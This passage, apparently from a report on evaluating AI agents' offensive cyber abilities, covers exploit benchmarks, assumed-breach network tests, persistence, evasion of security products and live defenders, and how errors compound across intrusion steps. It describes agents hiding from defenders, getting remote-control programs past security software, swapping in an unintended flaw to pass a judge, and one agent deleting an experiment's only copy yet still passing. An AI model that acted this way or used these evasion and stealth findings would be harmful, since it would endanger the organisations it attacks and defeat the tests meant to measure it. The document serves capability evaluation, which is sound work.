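For the same reason, giving up can be the right decision. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. This is a form of triage, but scoring it properly requires knowing which flaws are exploitable, and many ExploitGym tasks have no known exploit.

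In the main experiment, with protections off and a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Wang and colleagues then had each model retry the tasks it had solved, this time with the protections on. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. These drops probably exaggerate the effect of the protections. Each model had one attempt per task, so some of the original successes were lucky and might not have recurred even with the protections off. A fairer comparison would also repeat those tasks without protections.

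Scores have risen since. GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*.

### GPT-6 Astra on old and recent flaws

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model whose cyber ability it classified as "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares it with the company's previous model, without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users:

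| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 older flaws) | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench rebuilt with 20 flaws from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built the second test because it was concerned about contamination, meaning the model might have learned about the older flaws in training. OpenAI reports that in one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to run its code. On ExploitGym, the judge should have rejected this substitution.

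The two scores seem to measure different things, however, so the gap of 61 percentage points between them is not a measure of memorisation. On the original test, OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieved code execution, so a score of 100% means that GPT-6 Astra ran its own code at least once in every task. The 39.0% is probably the share of individual attempts that achieved code execution. It cannot be the share of flaws exploited at least once, because with only 20 flaws that would be a multiple of 5%. It also probably doesn't include partial credit, since a model that only reached the changed code each time would then score 12.5%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

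If GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 39% of attempts, its score under the best-of-five rule could be from 39% to about 92%. It would be 39% if the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others. It would be about 92% if every attempt on every flaw had the same 39% chance of success, because the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.61⁵, or about 8%. The choice between averaging attempts and taking the best one could therefore explain anywhere from none to most of the gap.

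The recent test is also harder in other ways. It includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone. According to Epoch AI, some of its flaws may not allow code execution, whereas the 41 older ones are known or strongly suspected to. The limit of 300 turns also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits.

### Memorisation or difficulty

GPT-6 Astra can do more than repeat old exploits. During the test on recent flaws, it found and used two zero-days. OpenAI also gave it 22 other targets, 21 of which contained a flaw that was not public. It succeeded on ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. In a longer trial, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The exploit first worked after 29 hours, on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections.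 The model needed another 12 hours to make it work on the official release.

Other models have succeeded with flaws too new to have been in their training data. Jaeho Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

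These successes make it unlikely that memorisation explains everything, but they don't show how much it added to the 100%. To find out, evaluators could start by scoring both sets of flaws in the same way, on the same kind of target and with the same budget. They should also compare similar flaws, because a different mix could change the score even without memorisation. On ExploitBench, for example, most models did better with flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, than with flaws in the component that speeds up JavaScript.

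The most convincing test would have to wait for a future model trained on data from after the summer 2026 flaws were published. Evaluators could give it those flaws along with new ones that experts consider equally difficult. A much higher score on the 2026 flaws would suggest memorisation. Similar scores would probably mean that the older ExploitBench flaws were just easier. But twenty flaws are too few for a precise answer. If success depends mainly on the flaw and little on luck, a score of 39% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

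Evaluators can also rewrite the code around an old flaw so that the flaw works the same way but a remembered exploit fails. They can spot recall in the transcripts when a model names the flaw it remembers, as GPT-6 Astra did, but a model could use a remembered exploit without mentioning it.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model remembered the exploit, because an agent that recalls a published exploit for the dealer server's flaw can get in just as well as one that works out its own. Results on older flaws therefore help judge the danger to machines that haven't been patched, while results on recent and unknown flaws are more relevant to machines whose owners install every fix promptly.

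### Whether the stage scores add up

The average share of checkpoints an agent passes doesn't measure how likely it is to break in. Suppose one agent passes eight of the 16 checkpoints on every flaw but never runs its own code, while another passes all 16 and runs its own code on half the flaws but passes none on the rest. Both average 50%, but only the second could get a foothold.

The average also depends on how evaluators combine attempts. If an agent runs its own code in one of five attempts and passes only the two easiest checkpoints in the other four, it scores 100% under OpenAI's rule. Epoch AI notes that the public ExploitBench leaderboard averages over attempts, so the same agent would score 30% there.

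Agents can also skip a stage. Some flaws make a program calculate something wrongly without crashing it. In one ExploitGym task, the input supplied to GPT-5.4 crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution, but only with the protections off. An evaluator who first required a crash in the normal version would have ended that run too early. ExploitBench avoids this by awarding all 16 checkpoints for code execution, but a full score therefore doesn't show that the agent can do each of the 16 things separately.

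An agent may also reach the goal through a flaw other than the intended one. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. Sometimes an agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally it decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues use the lower count as their main result so that they can compare agents on the same problem. Evaluators should report both counts, because an attacker would care about the higher one, and GPT-5.5 is much closer to Mythos Preview on that count.

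The right stages also depend on the kind of software. Lee and Brumley argue that exploiting a web application, which the dealer server may well be, is essentially a single step. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* instead divides each of its 100 web tasks into four stages and counts a task as solved only if the agent proves all four. In November 2026, the best model on its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 tasks. BB Arena also sells practice environments for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have much room to improve.

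A real attack takes more than getting code to run in a test. Lee and Brumley do not test whether an agent can add a useful payload, avoid security software, or make an exploit work when the agent is unsure which software version the target runs. Reliability also matters because, as Cheng and colleagues note, an attacker may get only one attempt. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically succeeded in two of three attempts.

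## Testing what happens after the break-in

A working exploit gives the outsider control of the dealer server, which holds nothing worth stealing. Getting from there to the payroll records takes other abilities, which evaluators can test even in agents that could never have broken in. Penetration testers also skip the break-in when they run an assumed-breach test. The client lets them into the network at the start, because a determined attacker will probably get in eventually, and they see how far they can go.

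### An assumed breach in a Windows network

Happe and Cito (2025) gave an AI agent this kind of test in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* They used Game of Active Directory, a public practice network named after Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. The network has five Windows servers and programs that imitate employees at work. The agent started with its own Linux machine on the network and a list of possible user names, but no passwords. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o carried it out.

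The agent took over at least one account in each of the six two-hour runs, even though about 36% of its commands overall were invalid. An account counted only if the agent recovered its password or successfully used stolen login data. The 11 takeovers involved only five different accounts.

Happe and Cito put the average cost at $17.47 per account, but this counts an account once for every run that took it over. The six runs cost about $139 in total, or $28 for each different account. Happe and Cito stopped after two runs in a row found nothing new. This is a weak stopping rule, because an account that the agent takes over in 10% of runs has a 53% chance of being missed in all six. The time limit probably also lowered the number of accounts found, since the average run ended with 6.5 promising leads that the agent had noted but not followed up.

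Both models are now old. Dos Santos (2026) tested a newer system on the same practice network in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*. The system uses specialised agents and has several models vote on decisions, and Dos Santos reports that it did substantially better than less structured agents. Liu and colleagues built eight larger networks with 156 machines, only 43 of which are on a route the attacker needs. Their best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks. However, the agents first had to break into the entry machine, and some agents didn't get past that step in some of the networks, so those failures don't show what they could have done inside.

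"Assumed breach" can therefore refer to several starting points. An agent may have only a connection to the network, as in Happe and Cito's study, or it may have an employee's account or control of a company machine. Each one leaves out a different amount of the attacker's work, so evaluators should state which they used.

### What each ability should achieve

For each ability, the evaluator needs an end state that would be useful to an attacker and a check that the agent can't pass by accident:

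| Ability | Valid end state | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Raising privileges | The agent has gone from an ordinary account to an administrator's on the same machine | It can read a new random code that only an administrator can open |
| Finding and reusing credentials | It has a working login that it did not start with | The login works, and the record of the run shows where the agent found it |
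| Lateral movement | It can act on another machine | It returns a code stored only on that machine |
| Persistence | It still has access after its original way in has closed | The evaluator changes passwords and restarts the machine, then asks for a new code |
| Remote control | It can direct the machine from outside | A new command returns the right result, and test files arrive intact in both directions |
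| Avoiding detection | It finishes the job before defenders notice or stop it | Defenders who don't know when the attack will happen report what they saw |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker has stolen or damaged what the intrusion was for | The evaluator compares the stolen files with a list of the valuable ones, or checks whether the business can still operate |

### Privileges, passwords and movement

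Raising privileges is the easiest of these to test, because everything happens on one machine. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) uses 12 Linux machines, each with one planted weakness. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) gives results for 12 such scenarios with ten runs each. A small Qwen model succeeded in 40.8% of the 120 runs, while a model of the same size with special training succeeded in 93%. All eight of the trained model's failures were on one scenario, which it solved in only two of ten runs. A professional with seven years' experience had solved about 75% of the scenarios, but spent only about five minutes on each.

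When each machine has only one weakness, the agent never has to choose which to pursue. Real machines also have weaknesses that don't help an attacker get any further.

Three files in Happe and Cito's network show how much the difficulty of finding credentials can vary. The first was a script with a password in it, which the agent spotted every time it analysed the file. The second was a message between two employees that contained a possible password. The agent recognised the names but never matched them to the employees' accounts or added the word to its list of guesses. The third held an encrypted password, which the agent failed to decrypt. A test that included only the script would overstate the agent's ability to find credentials.

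The practice network is public, so a model may have memorized the passwords during training. Happe and Cito searched the records for passwords that the agent used before it could have discovered them, and found none. Evaluators can avoid the problem by generating new passwords for every run.

Lateral movement depends on finding credentials, so a test that supplies them can easily overstate an agent's ability. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, agents took control of the company's wiki but did not search it properly for the login details that led to the next machine. No agent solved the task. Giving them those details at the start would have removed the step that stopped them.

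The number of machines an agent reaches also matters. Chen and colleagues used 65 tasks in which the agent must set up lasting access on other machines. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro each ran their installation steps on at least one target in 67.7% of tasks. They did so on every target in 33.8% and 23.1% of tasks respectively, so a test that stopped at the first machine would have missed the difference between them.

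### Keeping access

Persistence is poorly tested because most runs last a few hours and nothing restarts. An agent that spends time securing its access gains nothing and may run out of budget. But the outsider copies records slowly over several days, so losing access after one restart could end the intrusion.

Chen and colleagues' tests include restarts and cancelled logins, but these disruptions stopped surprisingly few footholds. GPT-5.6-sol had a working foothold in 48.3% of tasks before any disruption and in 44.8% after all the disruptions, so about 93% of its working footholds survived. For the other four models in the same setup, between 92% and 97% survived.

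These agents were given lasting access as their objective, so the results don't show whether an agent with a different goal would secure its access first without being told to. Liu and colleagues come closer to testing this, because some of their machines restart periodically while the agent is trying to take over the network.

A delayed objective would test persistence even better. The evaluator could put the payroll file on the finance system only on the third day, after a routine restart and a change of the maintenance password. To avoid waiting three days, the evaluator can save the state of the network, move its clocks forward, make the changes and start the agent again with its own notes. If the dealer server is still vulnerable, the agent can break in again. A real attacker might do that too, so the evaluator should count it as a success for the attack but not for persistence.

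Security controls make persistence much harder. On the same 128 tasks, Chen and colleagues' agents passed 18.8% to 40.6% without the controls and at most 13.3% with them. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and repeated it with small changes, a weakness that testing on a machine without controls would not reveal.

### Remote control without being stopped

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests remote control and one part of avoiding detection together. The agent receives a standard remote-control program and has to get it running on a Windows machine protected by a commercial security product. The program must stay running, connect to the evaluators' server, carry out a command, and transfer a file in each direction. These are good checks of the end result, because a program that starts but can't receive commands is useless to an attacker.

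Yuan and colleagues tested five small models on each combination of six security products and three remote-control programs, and the models passed 71 of 90 runs. As a control, they also tried the three programs unaltered, without any AI, and three of the 18 combinations passed. Those three combinations account for 15 of the 90 AI runs, so a pass in those runs is weak evidence that the agent evaded anything.

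A pass means only that the product did not block or stop the program. Alerts don't count, partly because the products don't report them in a uniform way. Yuan and colleagues add that an attacker may not care about alerts as long as the commands work. That is a poor assumption about the furniture company, where the outsider needs days and one curious IT employee could end the intrusion, though it may be true of a thief who needs ten minutes. The checks on the protected machine take less than two minutes, so they don't show whether anyone would have noticed later.

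Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* uses a wider definition of evasion, which includes avoiding detection by monitoring tools.

### Giving the agent a reason to hide

On an undefended range, a noisy attack works as well as a quiet one and is usually faster. In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that attacks noisily there may be unable to hide, or it may have correctly judged that hiding would waste time.

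One remedy is to score stealth separately. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) gave eight models 14 small tasks, each with a discreet solution and a reckless one. The models solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs, but did so discreetly in only 43.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best combined score, 53.8%. The order changes when only solved runs are counted. About 85% of Trinity Large Thinking's solutions were discreet, compared with 57% of Kimi K3's, although Kimi K3 solved far more tasks.

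These figures describe the models' habits more than their ability, because the instructions didn't mention stealth. The definition of recklessness also includes things a hired tester shouldn't do even if nobody would notice, such as deleting a customer's data. No defender was involved. Three of the eight language models tested also judged the records, by majority vote. Each pair of judges agreed in about 90% to 94% of cases, but both could still be wrong about what a security team would see.

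Testing against active defenders gives better evidence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag with no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a military-style network, the number of machines it compromised fell from 16 to zero. Several of the researchers work for vendors of cyber ranges and security tools, so they have an interest in showing that ranges need defenders.

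The defenders also repaired weaknesses, so the results are hard to interpret as a test of stealth. An attacker may have failed because the defenders had fixed the weakness it needed or because they caught it. To separate these causes, evaluators could add a third condition in which the defender makes the repairs and then leaves.

A defender can also notice an attacker quickly and still fail to stop it. On a business network, a smaller defending model spotted the attacker ten times faster than a larger one. The attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because the smaller model failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. A test should therefore record when the defender noticed the attacker, what it did, and what the attacker had taken by then.

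Live defenders are expensive and vary from run to run. A cheaper method is to count alerts and assume that each one has some chance of making the staff cut off the attacker. Suppose agent A gets the records in 80% of undefended runs and sets off five alerts on the way, while agent B gets them in 50% and sets off one. If the alerts are independent, their chances are:

| | No reaction to alerts | 5% chance per alert | 20% chance per alert |
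|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 62% | 26% |
| Agent B | 50% | 48% | 40% |

Agent A is more dangerous to a company that ignores most of its alerts, while agent B is more dangerous to one that investigates them. Evaluators should report several columns because they rarely know how attentive a victim will be. They should also tell the agent about the penalty if they want to measure its ability to hide. The range needs ordinary activity, including some that causes false alarms, so that not every alert reveals the attacker.

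### An administrator account is not the purpose

Many tests of this kind end with control of accounts or machines. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), a replication report on Happe and Cito's work of the same name, includes instructions for the agent to collect as many accounts as it can and gain access to computers. Dos Santos calls the compromise of Active Directory "the highest-impact outcome in internal penetration tests". This makes sense for a hired tester, because someone who controls every account could do almost anything.

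The outsider wants financial records, though. An administrator account at the furniture company would probably give access to them, but the outsider would still have to find them, recognise them and get them out. The outsider may not even need an administrator account, because a clerk in the accounts department can open the invoices without one. If the test's goal is to get an administrator account, an agent that used a clerk's stolen password would fail even if it took all the records.

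In many of Singer and colleagues' networks, the agent's goal is to steal data, and they count the machines whose critical data it has taken. Two of the networks have the same layout and goal, but in one the agent needs higher privileges to read the data. Comparing the scores on these two networks shows how much the privilege requirement hinders the theft, which a separate privilege test can't show.

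Even then, the data is often easy to recognise. A flag has a known format, so an agent can tell when it has found one, whereas a thief has to decide which of many thousands of documents are worth taking. Google's records of attempted misuse, which Rodriguez and colleagues analysed, show that attackers already ask for help identifying sensitive documents in large stores of data.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports a test of that ability. The researchers planted ten sensitive files on each test system, and the language models identified 63% to 69% of them on average. This figure is recall, so a model that marked every file as sensitive would have scored 100%. The study separately found consistently high rates of success when the program acted on the files it had chosen. For these older models, choosing the right files was harder than acting on them.

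For the furniture company, an evaluator could hide 40 valuable records among 20,000 ordinary files, including outdated price lists and an old payroll from a test system. The evaluator would limit how much the agent could copy out, because large transfers attract attention and because an agent with no limit could copy everything without identifying the valuable records. The score would be the share of the valuable records that arrived intact outside the network.

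Tests of sabotage and extortion need a different end state, because locking some files is not enough if the company can restore them from a backup within an hour. The evaluator can use a disposable copy of the network to check whether dealers can still place orders and how long recovery takes. The check can't show whether the company would pay a ransom, which depends on its managers, its insurance and what a week without orders would cost.

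## Calculating how errors compound across steps

An evaluator can estimate an agent's chance of completing a whole intrusion by multiplying its success rates on the individual steps. If the intrusion has n necessary steps and the agent completes each with the same probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, it completes the whole intrusion with probability pⁿ.

The Last Ones has 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish it in 0.95³² = 19% of runs, one that succeeds at about 97.9% would finish it in half, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish it in 72%. A test of single steps would show a difference of only four percentage points between the 95% and 99% agents, although the 99% agent finishes almost four times as often. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slow for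 this reason.

The calculated overall success rate also depends on what counts as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, and an agent with a 95% success rate per milestone would finish 63% of the time. Readers therefore can't interpret a per-step success rate unless the evaluator says how big the steps are.

Multiplying the steps' success rates is always correct if they are conditional rates from the same set of runs, because the product is then the share of runs that finished. The estimate can go wrong when evaluators replace those rates with a single average or with scores from isolated tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Each of the model's assumptions can fail, and some failures make the estimate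 too high while others make it too low.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An intruder whose first password fails can try another. Suppose each try at a step has an 80% chance of success, and the agent always notices when it has failed and can try up to three times. If the tries are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the success rate rises to 0.992. The chance of completing all the steps in a 32-step intrusion then rises from less than 0.1% to about 77%.

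Most of that gain disappears if the agent overlooks even a few of its failures. The table assumes that an unnoticed failure ends the intrusion:

| Share of failures the agent notices | Success per step with up to three tries | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.08% |
| 50% | 0.888 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.970 | 38% |
| All | 0.992 | 77% |

Agents often overlook their failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Software engineering agents often missed their mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them rich feedback. Agents operating computers tended to notice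 the mistake but stay stuck, so even the table's last row may be too optimistic.

During an intrusion, an agent gets clear feedback on some failures but not others. It can easily tell when a login is refused, but if it searches the dealer server and overlooks the maintenance password, it sees no error message and may conclude that there was nothing to find.

Retries also help less when they fail for the same reason. If half of the failures at a step have a cause that retrying can't fix, such as a file format the agent can't read, three tries raise the step's success rate only to 0.899. The chance of completing 32 steps is then about 3%, even if the agent notices every failure.

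A second check has the same limitation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that its value depends on how often it misses the errors that the first check missed. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if they are independent, but could miss almost 10% if both rely on the same misleading output.

An agent can also reduce errors by voting before it acts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to complete more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without a mistake. For each move, the system sampled answers from language models until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer is possible, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p = 0.8 and a lead of four votes,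 that is 0.996, which would give an 88% chance of getting 32 steps in a row right.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model usually misreads a settings file, more votes make the misreading more likely to win. The puzzle also came divided into small steps, whereas an intruder has to discover most of the steps along the way.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

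Some mistakes, such as locking the maintenance account or crashing the dealer server, leave no chance to try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* accounts for this by placing a run in one of three states: clean, carrying an error that the agent might still repair, or failed for good. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and that error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each later step.

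With these numbers, an agent that never repairs an error has a 38% chance of ending clean after 32 steps. A 25% chance of repairing the error at each step raises that to 79%. If an attentive security team increases the chance that an error becomes fatal at each step from 5% to 25%, the same agent ends clean only 61% of the time, even though its chances of making and repairing errors haven't changed.

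Evaluators can accidentally hide this effect by restoring the server after every failed try, which gives the agent unlimited second chances. A locked account should stay locked for the rest of the run unless the agent unlocks it.

An agent can also pass despite making irreversible mistakes. In one of the runs Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space and still received a pass. Similarly, an agent tested on a range might pass if it got the payroll records but crashed the dealers' ordering system on the way, though at the real company the crash would probably alert the IT staff.

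### Hard steps and hard networks

Using the average success rate gives too high an estimate when some steps are much harder than others. Suppose an agent succeeds at 31 steps with probability 0.99 each and at one with probability 0.2. The average is 0.965, so the formula predicts a 32% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 0.99³¹ × 0.2 = 15%. Making the agent perfect at the 31 easy steps would raise the true chance only to 20%, while raising its success rate on the hard step to 0.6 would triple it from 15% to 44%. Adding an independent second route around the hard step that works half the time would have the same effect without improving the agent's skills.

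Differences between networks have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of all companies' networks and 91% in the other half. Its average success rate per step is 95%, but it finishes all 32 steps in 72% of the easy networks and 5% of the hard ones, or 39% overall. That is twice the 19% the formula gives for the average rate, because the failures are concentrated in networks where the agent was likely to fail anyway.

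The same example shows when it helps to repeat a whole attack. If the agent attacks ten different companies once each, the runs are independent, each has a 39% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is 99%. If it attacks the same company ten times, that chance averages only about 70%, because the agent succeeds at least once in nearly every easy network but in only 39% of the hard ones. Repetition therefore helps a thief who will steal from anyone more than a spy who wants one company's designs.

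Failures can also cluster within a run. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. This could partly be because some tasks are harder throughout. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. They put errors into the record of a model's earlier work, and its later accuracy fell. The drop was smaller for models that reason before answering.

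### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields and measured each task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not already failed, it has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. If an agent's half-life h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h).

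Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes 20 hours, so an agent with a 20-hour half-life would finish it 50% of the time, and one with a 10-hour half-life would finish it 25% of the time. An agent would need a half-life of about 130 hours to finish it 90% of the time.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. The formula also predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% tasks were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

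In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard is constant if the parameter k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If an agent completes half of tasks of a given length, k = 0.6 implies that it would complete 20% of tasks four times as long, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But it would complete only 84% of tasks a tenth as long, compared with 93%. Ord also noted that estimates of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20 between two curves that fit the data about equally well.

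The failure rate may appear to fall only because runs in hard networks tend to fail sooner, even though the agent has not become more reliable. In the example of easy and hard networks, the average failure rate at the first step is 5%. By the end of step 32, about 94% of the surviving runs are in easy networks, so the failure rate at a 33rd step would be about 1.5%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

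Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises, however precise the data. A Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with all three, depending on how much the tasks differ. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. In 24-step chains, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from having to look up numbers in longer lists. A second model showed a larger drop when the chains grew from 48 steps to 96.

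Arithmetic chains are very different from intrusions, but an agent on a cyber range also has to find useful facts in a growing amount of text. An evaluator could run a similar experiment by giving the agent the range's first ten steps as a separate task and comparing the results with the same ten steps in full runs. If the agent does worse in the full runs, multiplying scores from short tasks will overestimate the agent's chance of finishing the range.

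### RangeBench

*RangeFactory*, published in August 2026, provides data on how errors compound in simulated intrusions. It started with 257 separate environments, each containing a publicly known flaw. An AI agent tried to exploit each flaw, succeeded in 239 environments and recorded how it did so. The other 18 lacked files needed to build them or did not behave consistently. A second agent tested what an attacker could do after each successful exploit, such as run commands, read files or reach other machines. A planning program then looked for flaws that could be exploited in sequence. For example, a flaw that only lets the attacker read files can't lead to one that requires running commands.

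The program considered 23,789 combinations and produced 1,840 candidate networks, each with three vulnerable machines in a row. An agent with instructions for every flaw then attempted each network, and the 1,148 it completed became a benchmark called RangeBench. These networks contain 287 different chains, each in four versions with about 7 to 50 visible machines. This selection favours chains that an AI agent can complete. A different model retried 150 of the rejected networks and completed 12.

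Four models then attempted the networks without the instructions. Each had one run per network and condition, limited to one hour and 300 turns. The table shows how often they took over the machines when they had the most information. The second-machine figures for the last three models are calculated from their published average progress.

| Model | First machine | First two | All three | Second, after the first | Third, after the second | First rate cubed |
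|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 87% | 87% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 79% | 83% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 77% | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% | 70% | 76% | 9% |

Cubing Kimi-K3's success rate on the first break-in would give a predicted completion rate of 40%, but it finished 55.7% of runs. The same calculation would give 9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, well under half its actual rate. The predictions are too low because once a model had broken into the first machine, it succeeded on each later one more often than it had on the first.

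One possible reason is that the runs that get past the first machine are mostly on easier chains. If Kimi-K3 had no chance in 15% of runs and an 87% chance at each machine in the rest, it would break into the first machine in 74% of runs, the first two in 64% and all three in 56%, almost exactly the published results. A shared skill could produce the same pattern, since an agent that can use its tools well enough to break into one machine can probably use them on the next. Refusals, which RangeBench counts as failures, could also produce it. A model that refuses at the start never reaches the second machine, while one that has already broken into a machine is probably less likely to refuse later.

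But the first machine may be harder to take over than the others. If Kimi-K3 had a 74% chance at the first machine and an 87% chance at each later one in every network, the results would look the same. The two explanations predict different results when an attacker can retry. With three attempts at each network, Kimi-K3 would finish about 81% of them if 15% are hopeless, and about 91% if all are equally difficult.

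Repeated runs could distinguish these explanations, because the agent would fail every time on a network it had no chance of breaking into. The benchmark has only one run per condition, but the researchers also recorded two Kimi-K3 runs on each network for a training dataset, giving the agent the most information in both. They could check how often the two runs had the same result.

### Why runs fail after the first machine

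In runs where they took the first machine, Kimi-K3 still failed to take all three 24.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Luna failed 47.0% of the time. The researchers call this a "sustained-compromise gap". Compounding alone can produce such a gap. An agent with an 87% chance of taking each of the two remaining machines will take both 76% of the time and fail 24% of the time. Each model's success rate at the third machine was about the same as its rate at the second, or higher, so the figures don't show the models getting worse as they go deeper.

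The gap is much larger when the agent knows less. RangeBench has three levels of information, and these are Kimi-K3's results in the collection of recorded runs:

| What the agent knows | Takes the first machine | Takes all three | Fails after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry address and the goal | 46% | 15% | 67% |
| Also a map of the network | 53% | 20% | 62% |
| Also the services, the flaw in each target and any passwords needed | 74% | 56% | 24% |

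The map made little difference, whereas the last level made a large one, but that level combines several kinds of help. Naming a well-known flaw may also help a model recall how to exploit it. A real intruder rarely starts with a list of the flaws and passwords on every machine, so the first row is a better guide to an unaided attack. The 24.5% figure is more relevant to an agent whose human partner has already studied the network.

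Some of the later failures probably happened because time ran out. In the largest networks, Kimi-K3's median run lasted 56.7 minutes, close to the one-hour limit. It compromised all three machines in 50.2% of runs there, compared with 60.8% in the smallest networks. An agent that spends 40 minutes on the first machine has 20 left for the other two. The later flaws may also be harder for some agents, or the agents may lose track of what they have found.

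The researchers acknowledge that runs would have to start from a standard foothold to show whether an agent failed because a flaw was hard to exploit or because it lost track of its work. For chains where an agent took over the first machine but not the second, an evaluator could start new runs with the first machine already under the agent's control and a full hour left. Frequent success would suggest that the earlier work had used up the agent's time or attention, although some runs might succeed because the agent had another try. To allow for that, the evaluator should also repeat the same chains from the beginning.

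## Checking isolated scores against complete intrusions

Evaluators can directly check whether scores on isolated parts predict performance on a complete intrusion by giving the same model both kinds of test. Irregular and AISI have each done this with several models. Models with excellent scores on the parts often did badly on longer attacks, and models that failed one part completely sometimes still finished a whole attack.

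### Irregular's results

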